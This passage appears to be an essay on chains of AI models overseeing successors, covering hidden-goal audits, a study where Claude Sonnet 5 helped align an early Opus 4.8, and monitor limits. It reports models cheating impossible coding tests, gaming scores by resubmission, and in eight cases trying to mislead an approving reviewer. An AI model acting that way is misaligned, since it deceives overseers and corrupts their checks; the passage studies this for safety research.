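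Suppose one in five candidate models has a hidden goal, and an audit catches 42% of those and never flags a model that has none. About 13% of the models that pass still have a hidden goal. The audit has reduced the risk by only about a third, and any model that slipped through would then run the next check. The auditing agents date from around the release of Claude 4, so current ones may do better, though the models they audit have also improved.

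A model with no hidden goal can still be a poor overseer. According to *How do we more safely defer to AIs*, developers who hand oversight to models also need those models to be good at aligning their successors and at reasoning where there is little feedback. Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that a model can pass a test for scheming and still misreport its results. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

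Each safety assessment therefore has to cover more than the next model's own behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if the next model will also do alignment research, developers must estimate whether anyone will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it. The Elo calculation leaves out the difficulty of judging research, because the winner of a game is always obvious.

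### A first real link

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried one step of such a chain with production models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. They measured ability with Epoch AI's capability index instead of chat ratings, and the two models scored 156 and 158. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress.

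The early version had received some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Sonnet 5 could write training data for it but not change the training method. An automated audit tested the resulting model for ten kinds of failure, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of these failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

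Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after its full alignment training. The 65% is probably a slight overestimate, because the researchers used the same audit to pick the best attempt.

This is encouraging evidence that a model can help align a slightly stronger one when people have already defined the failures and built a way to measure them. It is weaker evidence about overseeing a model that resists, because the early Opus 4.8 was not trying to defeat the process. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

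In the main experiments, copies of Opus 4.8 acted as AI researchers trying to improve much smaller models, and they sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In most of these cases, they resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer that had to approve the method. The monitor was also a copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that exploit a blind spot it shares with the researchers.

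Chen and colleagues also expect this kind of work to slow down relative to capability research. Each method in their main experiments took about 30 minutes to train, so they could make hundreds of attempts. More serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test would take far longer. If models keep improving at the same rate in the meantime, each overseer has to check a model further ahead of it. In the earlier example where the game favours overseers by 400 points, doubling the step from 200 to 400 points lowers the chance of a successful check from 76% to 50%.
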